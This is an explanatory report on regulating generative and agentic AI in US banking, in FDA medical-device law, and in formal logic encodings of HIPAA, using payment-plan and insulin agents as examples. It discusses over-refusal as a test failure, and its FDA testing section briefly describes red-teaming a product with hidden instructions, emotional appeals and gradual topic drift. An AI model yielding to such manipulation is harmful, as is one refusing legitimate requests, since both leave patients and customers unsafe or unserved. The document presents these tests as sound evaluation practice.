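The case for excluding generative and agentic AI is mostly that the 2011 method fits them poorly. Even the column that criticises SR 26-2 for not addressing them accepts that applying that method rigidly to language models created uncertainty and slowed careful deployment. The American Bankers Association welcomed the change as making room for responsible innovation. *Bowman* (Campbell, 2026) reported in July that Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, also favoured a lighter regulatory touch for low-risk uses of AI.

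A second opinion column, American Banker's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* (2026), goes further and calls validation before deployment "nearly impossible" for these tools, because their behaviour changes after release and employees find uses for them that the developers never foresaw. It also warns that a bank would be in more danger if an approval process suited to loan-loss models kept it from using AI to defend itself. Anthropic's Mythos model can find real software vulnerabilities at machine speed, and attackers probably have similar tools.

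This is a good argument against making every AI tool wait for a full validation, but a weaker one for having no guidance. The losses of 2008 hardly support the column's view that a bank can fully understand a credit model's behaviour in advance. SR 11-7 required monitoring after launch because models that pass their tests can still fail. If a bank learns less from checking an agent before launch than from checking a scorecard, later checks matter more for the agent, and banks could use advice on how to do them.

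The critical American Banker column makes a similar complaint. It argues that the OCC was right to remove a framework that did not fit, but took a risk by putting nothing in its place. Examiners can still ask, on grounds of safety and soundness, how a bank monitors its agents and who challenges them, and the bank has to guess which answers will satisfy the examiners. The column's proposed test of readiness is whether a bank could name, without making a phone call, the person accountable for each agent in its critical business. It cites a Deloitte report in which close to three-quarters of companies planned to deploy autonomous agents within two years, while only 21% had a mature way of governing them. Those figures describe companies in general, and banks may well be better prepared because they have kept model inventories for years.

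In September 2026, state attorneys general also warned Congress that AI threatened the financial system. *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026) describes them as urging Congress to go in the opposite direction from the federal bank agencies, which had left generative and agentic AI out of their model risk guidance.

Neither column measures how many projects SR 11-7 delayed or how many bad ones it stopped, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. The breadth of the exclusion is easier to judge. An agent's lack of a numerical output is a reason to rethink outcomes analysis, but not to stop listing agents, naming their owners or appointing independent critics. A narrower footnote could have kept those parts and set the others aside until someone worked out a substitute.

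### Questions from examiners

According to PYMNTS, bank examinations had begun to cover AI by June, and supervisors from the OCC and the Federal Reserve wanted to know whether an AI system could reach or infer data beyond its authorised limits, whether the bank could shut it down, and whether the bank's vendors and their subcontractors met the bank's standards. Including inference widens the first question, because an agent with no access to medical records could still work out that a customer has diabetes from regular payments to a pharmacy and a clinic.

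The supervisors reportedly meant only to learn how banks were using the technology. But a bank that is asked the same question at every examination will probably start treating it as a requirement.

Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes (2026) reported in *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* that by October three top US regulators were asking banks whether they used Chinese-developed technology, whether they used AI agents in cyber defence, and whether they could control increasingly autonomous systems. Some of the journalists' unnamed sources feared that cyberattacks or rogue agents could undermine global financial stability. A validator who compares predictions with outcomes is looking for wrong estimates, which are a different kind of failure.

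On September 16, the Conference of State Bank Supervisors released a playbook of AI questions for state examiners to use at state-chartered banks and state-licensed nonbank financial companies, according to the announcement carried by Targeted News Service. PYMNTS's *State Regulators Give Banks an AI Exam Playbook as Federal Gap Persists* (2026) notes that the playbook also lists documents examiners may request and covers the generative systems that the federal guidance omits.

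Its reach may matter as much as its content, because state agencies supervise most of the country's small banks, for which the federal agencies consider SR 26-2 less relevant. They also license businesses that bank guidance does not address, such as mortgage lenders and money transmitters. If the patient took the payment plan from one of these companies, a state examiner could ask about the agent even though no federal bank examiner would see it.

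### The OCC's framework of November 2026

The most detailed response came on November 4, when the OCC published *Super Intelligence* (2026), also known as Bulletin 2026-54, a framework for its own examiners meant mainly for generative and agentic AI. James Gallagher, the OCC's chief national bank examiner, signed both this framework and the April bulletin that excluded those systems. Banks need not assess themselves against the framework, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026).

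The OCC's official name for AI is "super intelligence", and its definition includes the technology's "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities". That wording will not help an examiner decide whether a particular program counts as AI. The OCC also disclosed that it prepared the framework with the help of AI and that a human reviewed, edited and approved the text, which fits the OCC's own definition of a human in the loop.

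The framework has sixteen components, grouped under six "pillars". Human supervision and cybersecurity each appear under two pillars. The questions in the last column are illustrations for the payment-plan agent and do not come from the OCC.

| Pillar | Components | A question about the payment-plan agent |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Defined purpose and permitted use | May the agent waive fees, or only spread the debt over time? |
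| Risk | Risk classification and criticality assessment | How much could a customer lose from a bad plan, and can the bank reverse it? |
| Control | Human supervision (in or on the loop); cybersecurity; privacy and data governance; legal compliance; management of model risk | What prevents the agent from using the diagnosis on the bill? |
| Oversight | Human supervision again; governance and accountability; monitoring of performance; reporting and transparency | Which executive is accountable for the agent's decisions? |
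| Resilience | Operational resilience; cybersecurity | Who deals with customers if the bank has to switch the agent off? |
| Assurance | Testing; documentation and auditability; third-party and vendor risk; internal audit and independent challenge | Can the bank reconstruct why one customer got better terms than another? |

The component on permitted use comes nearest to a behavioural requirement. Before launching an agent, and after any material change, a bank may document what the agent is for, what it is not for, who or what may call on it, which data and systems it may access, which actions it may take, and when a person must review its work or suspend it, according to Morrison Foerster. For the payment-plan agent, the bank might write:

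- The agent may offer plans of up to 24 months on debts below $5,000.
- It may read the customer's account and credit score, but not uploaded medical documents.
- It may not change credit limits or report a customer to a credit bureau.
- It must pass the case to an employee if the customer disputes the bill or mentions bankruptcy.

SR 11-7 also told banks to record the limits on a model's use, but those limits applied mainly to the people who relied on its estimates. Here the bank restricts the software itself, and it can enforce much of the list through ordinary access permissions. An agent without access to the credit-limit system can't change a credit limit, however a customer words the request. The last item is harder to enforce, because the agent has to recognise a dispute even when the customer doesn't use the word.

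The OCC's November framework also takes a different approach to ranking risk. Under SR 26-2, a model's complexity adds to its inherent risk. The framework instead suggests ranking each use by its potential consequences, the *transfer of agency* (how much deciding and acting the bank hands over) and the degree of human oversight. Other relevant factors include whether the bank can reverse a decision, how sensitive the data is, and how broad the agent's permissions are. An agent that drafts a payment plan for an employee to send would therefore rank lower than one that sets up the plan itself, even if both run on the same foundation model. The OCC's example of high risk, a simple rules-based agent that can start payments, would not count as a model under SR 26-2, which excludes fixed rules as well as agents.

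Ranking by consequence is better for most bank software, because customers lose the same money whether a sophisticated program or a simple one misdirects it. Sophistication should still carry some weight, because a more capable agent can do more with the same permissions. For example, it could combine two permitted searches to infer something that neither reveals alone. A bank that assessed only an agent's permissions would miss this difference when it moved to a stronger model.

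Several components address the problems that made agents a poor fit for the 2011 method. The model risk management component brings back some of the principles that the agencies had declined to apply in April, but lets the bank adjust the scope, frequency and independence of its checks for systems that vary between runs or that a supplier changes continuously. Monitoring may cover average performance and also rare events that could cause serious harm. The fee that the agent wrongly waives once in 200 conversations is a minor example. Data governance extends to new data that a system creates, such as prompts and logs. Security reviews may consider how an attacker could exploit the breadth of an agent's permissions. The resilience component also covers outside agents that deal with the bank, so an examiner could ask what happens when the patient's own AI assistant negotiates the plan.

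The OCC tells examiners not to treat AI as a separate category of risk. If a bank's AI agent offers illegal terms, the examiner would record a compliance problem, just as if an employee had made the offer. This avoids a second rulebook for conduct that the law already covers. But an agent's failure can involve compliance, security and vendor management at once, and a bank that divides the problem among three departments may have no one looking at the agent as a whole. The OCC seems aware of this, because it suggests using the framework to trace how an AI risk passes from one category to another.

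### Britain, Canada and Singapore

Other regulators with similar traditions kept generative AI within their rules on models, or wrote rules for it alongside them. Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, has applied its statement SS1/23 since May 2024. The statement's definition of a model is largely taken from SR 11-7 but includes qualitative as well as quantitative outputs, so it can cover an agent's decision to offer a payment plan. The statement applies only to firms with permission to use their own models to calculate capital requirements, which excludes many smaller banks.

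Canada's Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions included AI and machine learning in its definition of a model when it completed Guideline E-23 in September 2025. The guideline takes effect in May 2027 and covers insurers as well as banks. Singapore's central bank, the Monetary Authority of Singapore, proposed separate guidelines on AI risk in November 2025. These would apply to all financial institutions and cover generative AI and agents. Institutions would keep an inventory of their AI uses and assess each use by its impact, its complexity and how heavily they rely on it.

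These choices do not make agents any easier to validate. A British bank that enters its payment-plan agent in the model inventory still has no prediction to compare with an outcome, and its reviewers face the same open-ended inputs as American reviewers. But the bank does know where the agent belongs, who has to review it and whether it needs an owner. British and European supervisors have also been looking beyond model risk. Anand and colleagues reported that in October 2026 the Bank of England and the European Central Bank were pressing banks to improve their recovery plans, because the two central banks feared that AI could disrupt financial markets sooner than they had expected.

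This result is awkward for a bank that operates in both the UK and the US. If SS1/23 applies to its London subsidiary, the subsidiary would list the payment-plan agent as a model and assign an independent validator. The bank's New York office could run the same agent, on the same foundation model, and leave it out of the model inventory.

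## How do medical device rules decide what a generative AI system may do?

The bank agencies left generative AI out of their guidance because of its underlying technology, whereas medical device law starts from what a manufacturer claims its product is for. The FDA "does not regulate GenAI as such; it regulates medical devices", according to its August 2026 discussion paper, as quoted in Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026). A language model therefore has no status of its own under device law. The intended use of a product built on one also helps determine the product's risk class.

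### From claim to evidence

Section 201(h)(1) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act defines a device as an instrument, machine or similar article that its maker intends for diagnosing, curing, mitigating, treating or preventing disease, or for affecting the structure or functions of the body. FDA's *Generative Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices* (2025), a briefing for the agency's outside advisers, reproduces this definition. Software that suggests an insulin dose is intended for treatment, so it meets the definition unless an exclusion applies, but software that turns a consultation into an insurance claim does not meet it.

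Under its regulations, the FDA infers a company's intent from evidence such as labels, advertisements and what its sales staff say. A company that advertises better control of blood sugar can't disclaim that intent by printing "not medical advice" under every answer. But the regulations have specified since 2021 that a company does not give an authorised device a new intended use merely by knowing that doctors use it for something else.

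Devices fall into three classes: Class I for low risk, Class II for moderate risk and Class III for high risk. Most Class I devices need no FDA review before sale. Other devices have three main routes to market.

The most common route to market is the *510(k)*, named after a section of the Act. The manufacturer shows that its product is "substantially equivalent" to a *predicate*, a device already legally on sale. The two must have the same intended use, and any difference in technology must not raise new kinds of questions about safety or effectiveness. Most AI-enabled devices reached the market this way, according to the Congressional Research Service. If a product of low or moderate risk has no suitable predicate, the manufacturer can submit a *De Novo* request, which asks the FDA to create a new classification with its own requirements. Later products can then use that product as their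 predicate. Class III devices normally need *premarket approval*, which requires the manufacturer to prove safety and effectiveness with evidence about the product itself, usually including clinical trials.

A 510(k) is usually cheaper than premarket approval, so a company has good reason to describe a new product as a version of an old one.

### The exclusion for decision support

Of the exclusions that Congress made for software in 2016, the one that matters most for a hospital's AI covers *clinical decision support*, software that helps a professional make decisions about a patient. To qualify under section 520(o)(1)(E), the software must meet four conditions:

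- It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from measuring equipment.
- It displays, analyses or prints medical information.
- It supports a health care professional or makes recommendations to one.
- The professional can independently review the basis for a recommendation, and so need not rely primarily on it.

Small design choices could determine whether the insulin agent counts as a device. The FDA's 2022 guidance treated a single laboratory glucose result as medical information, but readings from a continuous glucose monitor as a pattern. Connecting the agent to such a monitor could therefore turn it from excluded software into a device. An agent that advises the patient directly fails the third condition whatever data it uses.

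Independent review is difficult with generative AI. A language model can always give reasons for a dose, but those reasons may not describe how it arrived at the number. If the software shows only the reasons, the doctor can judge little beyond how convincing they sound. The doctor can recalculate the dose without relying on them if the software also shows the readings, the patient's weight and the published formula.

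The FDA loosened its reading of the exclusion in January 2026. Its 2022 guidance had treated software that gives one specific recommendation, instead of a list of options, as a device. Under the new guidance, the agency does not intend to enforce device requirements against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the other conditions are met. The definition itself has not changed, since only Congress can change it. The new guidance gives an insulin agent limited help, because doctors can often defend a range of doses.

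### A product that can answer anything

The intended use of a program that marks suspected tumours on scans is easy to define. In November 2024, Aldo Badano, who directs an FDA division that works on software reliability, said that defining the intended use of generative products was one of the scientific challenges for regulators because the products' inputs and outputs are open-ended, RAPS reported. He thought many of the challenges he listed also existed in other technologies, but that generative AI made them worse.

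Suppose a hospital buys an assistant whose maker claims only that it summarises charts. A doctor reads a summary and types, "What should tonight's insulin be?" If the assistant replies with a number, it has helped treat the patient, even though its maker has made no new claim.

The maker could claim more from the start, for example that the assistant "answers clinicians' questions about their patients", but it would then have to show that the assistant performs well across most of medicine. If the maker keeps the narrow claim, it has to make the software refuse the insulin question. A tumour detector can do only what its intended use describes, but a conversational product can do more, so its intended use becomes a behavioural requirement that the software may fail to meet.

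Many makers avoid medical device rules by claiming no medical purpose. The FDA's 2025 briefing cites estimates of tens of thousands of mental health apps, most of them sold as wellness products that the agency has not reviewed. By then, the FDA had authorised fewer than twenty digital devices for mental health, and none of them used AI.

### UpDoc's language model

Reports conflict on whether the FDA has authorised any generative device. The Congressional Research Service found none, and MedTech Dive wrote in September 2026 that no device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way. Yet in June 2026 UpDoc announced that the FDA had cleared its diabetes app. According to the law firm Steptoe, UpDoc bills it as the first FDA-cleared medical software with "patient-facing large language models". Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026) dates the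 clearance (K253281) to December 23, 2025.

The public record confirms the clearance but contains no reference to AI or a language model. FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* describes prescription software for adults with type 2 diabetes. A health care provider sets the type of insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the rule for adjusting them and the target blood glucose. The patient reports readings, meals, symptoms and missed doses by typing or speaking to a "Conversation Service", also called the UpDoc Agent. The software then calculates an instruction from the provider's settings. Steptoe explains that the language model handles the conversation and a fixed algorithm calculates the dose.

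Suppose the doctor's instruction is to add 2 units if the average of three morning readings exceeds 130, up to a maximum of 40 units. A tester can check that rule completely, and nothing the patient says can change it. But the rule can still receive a wrong number from the conversation. If the readings are 125, 128 and 115, the average is about 123 and the dose stays the same. If the software hears "one-fifteen" as "one-fifty", the average becomes about 134 and the patient takes 2 extra units. The fixed rule makes the system safer by limiting the size of the mistake, but the language model still affects the dose.

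The FDA cleared UpDoc as a Class II device equivalent to the d-Nav System, an older product with the same intended use. The published comparison lists only two differences, the supported insulins and a plan for future changes, which must leave the dosing logic deterministic. It does not list the conversation as a difference. UpDoc submitted usability studies with patients and providers and documentation of its software and cybersecurity, but no clinical study. The FDA's reviewers may have seen tests of the conversation that the public summary leaves out. The FDA's database entry, *510(k) Premarket Notification*, lists the product as "Calculator, Drug Dose".

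If UpDoc describes its product correctly, the FDA has cleared a device that contains a language model, and the statements that the agency has authorised no generative AI are too broad. But UpDoc's clearance does not cover a language model that chooses the treatment. Another company could now cite UpDoc as a predicate for a device that uses a language model in the same way. A company whose model picks the dose would find that harder, because this difference in technology raises new questions about safety.

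### The two axes in the FDA's discussion paper

On August 18, 2026, the FDA's device centre published a 30-page discussion paper that sets out a possible way of regulating these products and asks the public 26 questions. According to the web page for FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, the paper is neither draft nor final guidance and does not address whether the agency has the legal authority for the approaches it discusses. Many companies had expected draft guidance, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). The law firm notes that the FDA published its first discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and the main guidance years later, and that policy emerged from individual clearances in the meantime. UpDoc's clearance may also shape policy.

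The paper assesses the risk of each software function on two axes. One is how independently the function acts, and Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* lists four positions on it:

- *Informational, non-directive*: for example, a score for the risk of a future heart attack or stroke.
- *Informational, action-directing*: for example, a strongly worded recommendation to seek emergency care.
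- *Action-taking, supervised by a health care professional*.
- *Action-taking, fully autonomous*.

The other axis is how much harm could result from relying on a wrong output, from limited to severe. Both axes matter, so an autonomous function is not always the riskiest. MedTech Dive reports that the FDA contrasts software that prescribes antibiotics for strep throat by itself with software that starts clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke. Innolitics reports that advice to put hydrocortisone on poison ivy ranks low, while advice on whether to go to hospital with chest pain ranks high, although both are only information.

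The FDA judges how directive an output is by its substance, so adding "talk to your doctor" to an instruction does not make it less of an instruction. A function may rank higher if it addresses patients, who often can't check what it tells them, and the law firm Wilson Sonsini adds that the same output may carry different risks for a generalist and a specialist. For conversations, the FDA would look at how a realistic exchange develops, since a chat that begins with general information can end by telling someone what to do. This is a sensible answer to the chart-summary problem because it considers what the software says as the conversation continues, not only what its maker claims.

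*Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) compares the grid to ISO 14971, the international standard for managing device risks, which combines the probability of harm with its severity. A more independent agent gets less oversight, so its wrong outputs are more likely to do harm. If an agent suggests a wrong dose once in 100 cases and doctors catch nine in ten of those errors, one patient in 1,000 receives a wrong dose. If the same agent sets the dose itself, at the same error rate, and nobody catches the errors, one patient in 100 does. The nine-in-ten catch rate is an assumption, and it is generous if the doctor is busy.

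### Where the insulin agent falls

The hospital's insulin agent could take three forms. The FDA's examples place advice on adjusting *basal* insulin high on the grid. The other placements below are inferences.

| Version | Activity | Harm from a wrong output | Likely status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information: shows the doctor recent glucose results, kidney function and the hospital's dosing guideline | Informational, non-directive | Possibly severe, if a missing result leads to a wrong dose | Perhaps excluded as decision support |
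| Suggestion: "Raise the evening dose from 20 to 24 units" | Informational, action-directing | Severe, since too much insulin can kill | A device if addressed to the patient; arguable if addressed to a doctor who can check the basis |
| Autonomous adjustment: changes the dose in the patient's pump | Action-taking, fully autonomous | Severe | A device |

These versions differ mainly in how much the software does unaided, and less on the harm axis, because insulin is dangerous in all of them. In the original example, a doctor had to approve the suggested dose. If clicking "approve" also makes the agent enter the order, the function moves from suggestion to supervised action, even though the screen looks almost the same to the doctor.

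A manufacturer could place its product on the grid and still not know what to do next. Covington notes that the paper does not explain which functions count as devices, how much evidence each part of the grid would require, or how the grid relates to Classes I, II and III.

European Union law connects harm to risk class more directly. Under Rule 11 of the Medical Device Regulation, software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment is at least Class IIa. It is Class IIb if those decisions could seriously damage someone's health, and Class III if they could cause death or irreversible harm. An insulin adviser would probably be IIb or III, and would have to be examined before sale by a *notified body*, an independent assessor designated by a national government. The EU has no equivalent exclusion for advice whose basis a doctor can review. Its AI Act also treats AI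 devices that need this assessment as high-risk, which adds duties on data quality, record-keeping and human oversight. The Act originally applied those duties to devices from August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as August 2028, and in December 2025 it proposed moving medical devices to a part of the Act where most of the duties would not apply directly.

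### Ten things to test

The FDA's paper describes a *competency-based* approach that the agency is considering for assessing evidence on software that can receive any input, before it is sold. The approach draws on how medicine assesses doctors. An examining board can't test a doctor on every patient they might meet, so it samples their knowledge and judgement, and the doctor then practises under supervision.

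It would begin with *benchmarking*, which means running many standard test cases without real patients. The tests would apply to the final product, including its instructions, data sources and safety filters. A foundation model's score on a medical exam would therefore be weak evidence of how a product built on it performs. The paper proposes ten elements, and a maker would use those relevant to its product's intended use and risk. The descriptions below follow Innolitics, and the insulin tests are illustrations.

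| Element | What the tests would look for | A test for the insulin agent |
|---|---|---|
| Safety-critical recognition and escalation | Recognising danger in time, without sending too many or too few people for care | The patient mentions shaking and sweating during a chat about meals |
| Scope maintenance and boundary adherence | Staying within the intended use under pressure or manipulation, without refusing proper requests | A parent asks for a child's dose from a product for adults |
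| Calibration, uncertainty and clinical deferral | Avoiding false confidence when information is disputed or out of date | The last kidney test is two years old |
| Clinical knowledge and task fidelity | Current guidelines, drug interactions and special groups of patients | The patient has just started taking steroids |
| Information gathering and analysis | Asking follow-up questions before settling on an explanation | High readings might come from missed doses |
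| Quantitative and measurement analysis | Dosing sums, unit conversions and implausible values | A reading of "8" is ordinary in one common unit and nearly impossible in the other |
| Communication and comprehension | Clear and humane language that does not encourage blind trust | A patient who reads poorly can repeat the dose correctly |
| Robustness, reliability and reproducibility | Consistent answers when the tester repeats, rewords or reorders the input | The same chart lists its results in a different order |
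| Subgroup performance | Equal quality across demographic groups, dialects, accents and levels of literacy | Spoken readings from patients with strong accents |
| Agentic competencies, for agents only | Planning within safe limits, noticing tool errors and stopping for a person before irreversible steps | The laboratory system fails to respond and returns an old value |

Tests of boundary adherence would check whether a product keeps to its intended use. Testers would try to talk it out of its role through hidden instructions, emotional appeals or a long conversation that gradually changes the subject. A maker could no longer rely on a label saying that the product only summarises charts, and would need test results showing that it declines to do other things.

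The same element counts *over-refusal*, declining a request that the product should handle, as a failure. Without that rule, a product that refused everything would look safest. A patient whose insulin app won't discuss a missed dose has to guess, call a clinic or search the internet, and any of these could be worse than a competent answer.

The same applies to unnecessary referrals. In 1,000 conversations that include 20 real emergencies, an app that sends everybody to hospital misses no emergencies, but it also sends 980 people who didn't need to go. An app that catches 19 emergencies and sends 49 of the other people unnecessarily misses one emergency and spares 931 people the trip. Whether that trade-off is acceptable depends on how serious the missed emergency is. Testers have to judge that before they can set a pass mark, and they can't get the answer from a benchmark.

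Makers would set their methods and pass marks in advance for all ten elements. The FDA would expect the experts who judge the answers, and any language model used as a judge, to be independent of both the maker and the developer of the foundation model.

### Five kinds of clinical confirmation

A product could pass these tests and still fail on a ward, so the paper adds *clinical confirmation*, under real or realistic conditions. Innolitics lists five methods, in rising order of rigour and of patients' exposure to the product:

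- *Retrospective evaluation*: the insulin agent works through the charts of past patients.
- *Shadow deployment*: it runs alongside current care, but nobody treating the patient sees its answers.
- *Standardised patient interactions*: trained actors play patients and talk to it.
- *Clinician adjudication*: qualified clinicians judge its performance on real cases.
- *A prospective study*: researchers follow new patients while the product is in use, sometimes in a randomised trial.

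The FDA says not every product would need a prospective study, but the alternatives suit some products better than others. A past chart is a fair test for an agent that reads a chart and proposes one dose, but a much weaker test for an agent that interviews patients, because the chart records answers to somebody else's questions. Shadow deployment has a similar weakness, since patients can't answer questions they aren't shown. Actors can answer, so the third method may be the first that properly tests a conversation, but it can't show how the agent handles a patient who is typing with low blood sugar.

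Testers also need something to compare an open-ended answer with. The standards the FDA suggests include the consensus of a panel of qualified clinicians and the performance of a median clinician in practice. These could give different results, since an agent might adjust insulin better than the median doctor but still fall short of what a panel of specialists would recommend. According to Wilson Sonsini, the FDA also asks whether to sometimes compare the product with the care a patient would otherwise get, which may be none. That standard would favour a mediocre product in a town without a diabetes clinic. There is a strong case for using it if the product serves that town, but not if the maker then sells the product to teaching hospitals.

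The firm also notes that it may be right to test the doctor and the AI together. With the version that makes suggestions, the patient receives whatever dose the doctor approves, so a test of the software alone would not show which errors the doctor catches or which good suggestions the doctor rejects.

### What the comments dispute

The FDA received more than 500 comments, which RAPS's *GenAI* describes as offering competing advice. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports using the two axes to think about risk and evidence, but opposes using them to decide a product's class or route to market, which it says existing law already governs. The Chamber also worries that a small difference in how a product is described would move it to a part of the grid with much heavier requirements, leading manufacturers to design around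 the boundaries instead of the risk. Device law already has a sharp boundary like this between decision support and devices, and the insulin agent could cross it by connecting a glucose monitor.

The Chamber objects to any presumption that products for patients are riskier. It contrasts a tool that gathers information for a future appointment with one that recommends an immediate change of medicine. As Innolitics describes the FDA's position, patient-facing functions *may* rank higher in risk, so the two sides disagree less than the objection suggests. For insulin at home, the FDA's position is more persuasive, because the patient is often the only person who could notice a wrong dose before injecting it.

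The Chamber also objects to the word "competency", since it may imply that a system has general, human-like ability. It wants tests of particular tasks under defined conditions, such as gathering information or recognising when a patient needs urgent care. Much of the FDA's list already covers such tasks. But the concern is partly justified, because a model's exam results support narrower conclusions than a doctor's. A doctor who can calculate a difficult dose can nearly always calculate an easy one, whereas language models sometimes fail at tasks that look easier than those they have just done well.

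Doctors and hospitals are more concerned with who answers for mistakes. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that provider groups want the FDA to make technology companies responsible for the products' safety and performance, because the companies are best equipped to evaluate them. That is true of the model and its tests but less true of the setting where the product is used, since the hospital decides which records the agent can read and how many suggestions a doctor has to check in an hour.

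An older dispute is whether the FDA needs new rules at all. After the agency's 2024 meeting on generative AI, the device industry group AdvaMed argued that the FDA's existing powers were sufficient, while the American College of Radiology wanted the routes to market updated (Al-Faruque, 2025, *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI*). UpDoc's clearance gives AdvaMed's argument some support, but only for a product whose language model had no part in the dosing decision.

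Lenz, a device regulation specialist writing on an FDA law blog, thinks the paper is less novel than its vocabulary suggests, because benchmarking and clinical confirmation are essentially the verification and validation that device makers already do. The more serious criticism is that pass marks should come from a product's design requirements, and the paper does not discuss how to write those requirements for software whose outputs vary. Lenz says this question should arguably come before any discussion of risk or testing. For example, before a maker can judge an agent's answers in thousands of test conversations about insulin, someone has to write down what the agent should say.

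## Can a legal duty be turned into a rule that an AI system can be tested against?

Someone has to write a legal duty as a requirement before anyone can test an AI system against it, the same problem Lenz saw in the FDA's paper. For an agent at a hospital or bank, that means restating the duty so that a tester can mark the agent's conduct as right or wrong.

Lawyers distinguish between *rules* and *standards*. A rule defines in advance what counts as a breach. "Encrypt stored patient records" is a rule, and a tester can check it by inspecting the storage. A standard sets an aim or a degree of care, and someone decides later whether it was met in a particular case. HIPAA's duty to use no more patient information than is necessary for the purpose is a standard.

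Suppose an agent reads 40 items from a patient's chart to prepare an insurance claim. One reviewer thinks 10 would have been enough and another thinks 40 was reasonable, so whether the agent passes depends on who marks the test. To settle this, they would have to agree on what the claim was for and what would have gone wrong with less information. The answer might also differ for the next patient.

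Rules are easier to test than standards, but they fit some cases badly. An agent limited to reading 30 items could obey the rule while reading a psychiatric consultation it didn't need, then break it when a complicated claim required 31. A rule can also contain a standard. The current Security Rule lets an organisation leave stored data unencrypted if it documents a good reason, and someone must judge whether the reason is good enough.

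### Contextual integrity

Computer scientists tried to make HIPAA checkable by machine long before language models could read it. Much of their work uses *contextual integrity*, a theory that the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum set out in 2004. It treats privacy as the appropriate flow of information in a given setting, which is different from secrecy or from a person's control over their own data. Datta, Blocki and colleagues, in *Understanding and Protecting Privacy*, describe a privacy norm as depending on five things:

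- the sender
- the recipient
- the subject, meaning the person the information is about
- the type of information
- the *transmission principle*, the condition under which the information passes, such as consent or confidentiality

A hospital that sends glucose readings to the patient's doctor in confidence follows the norms of health care. If it sends the same readings to the patient's bank, most people would see a violation, even though only the recipient has changed. Applying the theory also involves judging whether the norm itself is defensible. According to *Countering Privacy Nihilism* (2025), a norm is legitimate if it supports the purposes and values of its setting. A tester can't determine from a log whether a norm does this.

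Barth, Datta and colleagues (2006), in *Privacy and Contextual Integrity*, translated parts of the theory of contextual integrity into formal logic, but they could not enforce everything they could state in it. According to the *Report on the NSF Workshop on Formal Methods for Security* (2016), enforcement was limited to a simpler logic that cannot express general statements about "every patient" or "any recipient".

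Lam, Mitchell and Sundaram (2009), in *A Formalization of HIPAA for a Medical Messaging System*, translated part of HIPAA into Prolog, a logic-based programming language, and tried it in a prototype of a hospital's messaging website. A public version, Stanford's *HIPAA as Logic Program*, shows the code beside the law and covers two sections of the regulations as they stood in February 2006. The Privacy Rule changes of November 2026 add a permission to one of those sections, so without an update the program would reject some disclosures that the law will soon allow.

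### One HIPAA clause in symbols

The most complete attempt is *Experiences in the Logical Specification of the HIPAA and GLBA Privacy Laws* (DeYoung, Garg and colleagues, 2010). It encodes 84 HIPAA clauses and 15 from the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act (GLBA), which covers financial privacy. Barth's group had earlier encoded five HIPAA clauses as a trial.

One of these clauses, section 164.506(c)(2), lets a covered entity disclose patient information for a health care provider's treatment activities. In their logic it becomes:

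activerole(p₁, covered-entity) ∧ activerole(p₂, provider(q)) ∧ (t ∈T phi) ∧ (u ∈U treatment(p₂))

The symbol ∧ means "and", so all four conditions must hold. The table applies them to a hospital agent that sends glucose readings to a patient's family doctor.

| Symbols | Meaning | In the example | How to settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| p₁, p₂, q | Sender, recipient and subject | Hospital, family doctor, patient | Message records |
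| activerole(p₁, covered-entity) | The sender is currently acting as a covered entity | The hospital is | A list of organisations and roles |
| activerole(p₂, provider(q)) | The recipient is currently acting as a health care provider for the subject | The family doctor is | A list of staff and their patients |
| t ∈T phi | The information, t, is a type of protected health information | Glucose readings are | Software for labelled fields; harder for free text |
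| u ∈U treatment(p₂) | The purpose, u, is a type of treatment by the recipient | Adjusting insulin is | Usually human judgement |

This formula is only one of HIPAA's permissions. The logic combines all the clauses as follows:

lawful = (P₁ ∨ P₂ ∨ …) ∧ (R₁ ∧ R₂ ∧ …)

Each P is a permission, each R is a restriction, and ∨ means "or". A disclosure is lawful if it meets at least one permission and every restriction. Sending psychotherapy notes to another doctor for treatment meets the permission above, but a restriction still requires the patient's authorisation, with a few exceptions.

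Now suppose the information goes to the company hosting the hospital's AI model. This permission then fails, unless the hospital can treat the company as the doctor's tool and enter the doctor as p₂. The formula produces a result either way, but it can't determine whether the company or the doctor is the recipient.

### The terms that need human judgement

Purpose is easy to identify in the insulin example because the example states it. A real log would show that glucose readings went to a doctor, but not whether the doctor wanted them for treatment or for a drug trial. Some clauses also depend on beliefs. HIPAA lets a hospital alert the police to a death if it suspects that a crime caused it, and DeYoung and colleagues represented the suspicion with a yes-or-no term for a person to fill in. A programmer could treat the minimum necessary standard the same way, with a term called "necessary",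 but the term would not settle how much information is necessary.

DeYoung and colleagues estimated how much human checking each of the 84 HIPAA clauses would need. Seventeen would need none for individual disclosures, and another 30 would need only a little, from a trained non-expert. The other 37 would need substantial work by medical or legal experts. These estimates are judgements from reading the clauses, not measurements from a hospital, and they leave out the broadest duties, such as setting standards to keep customers' records secure, because the researchers didn't try to encode those. But language models can now classify much of the free text that would have needed a clerk in 2010, though they sometimes make mistakes.

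Writing the law in logic also exposed questions that its drafters had left open. For example, DeYoung and colleagues found that HIPAA does not specify whether a recipient who gets information from a hospital for one purpose must use it only for that purpose afterwards. This matters for an agent with a memory, which might receive a test result for treatment and reuse it months later for something else.

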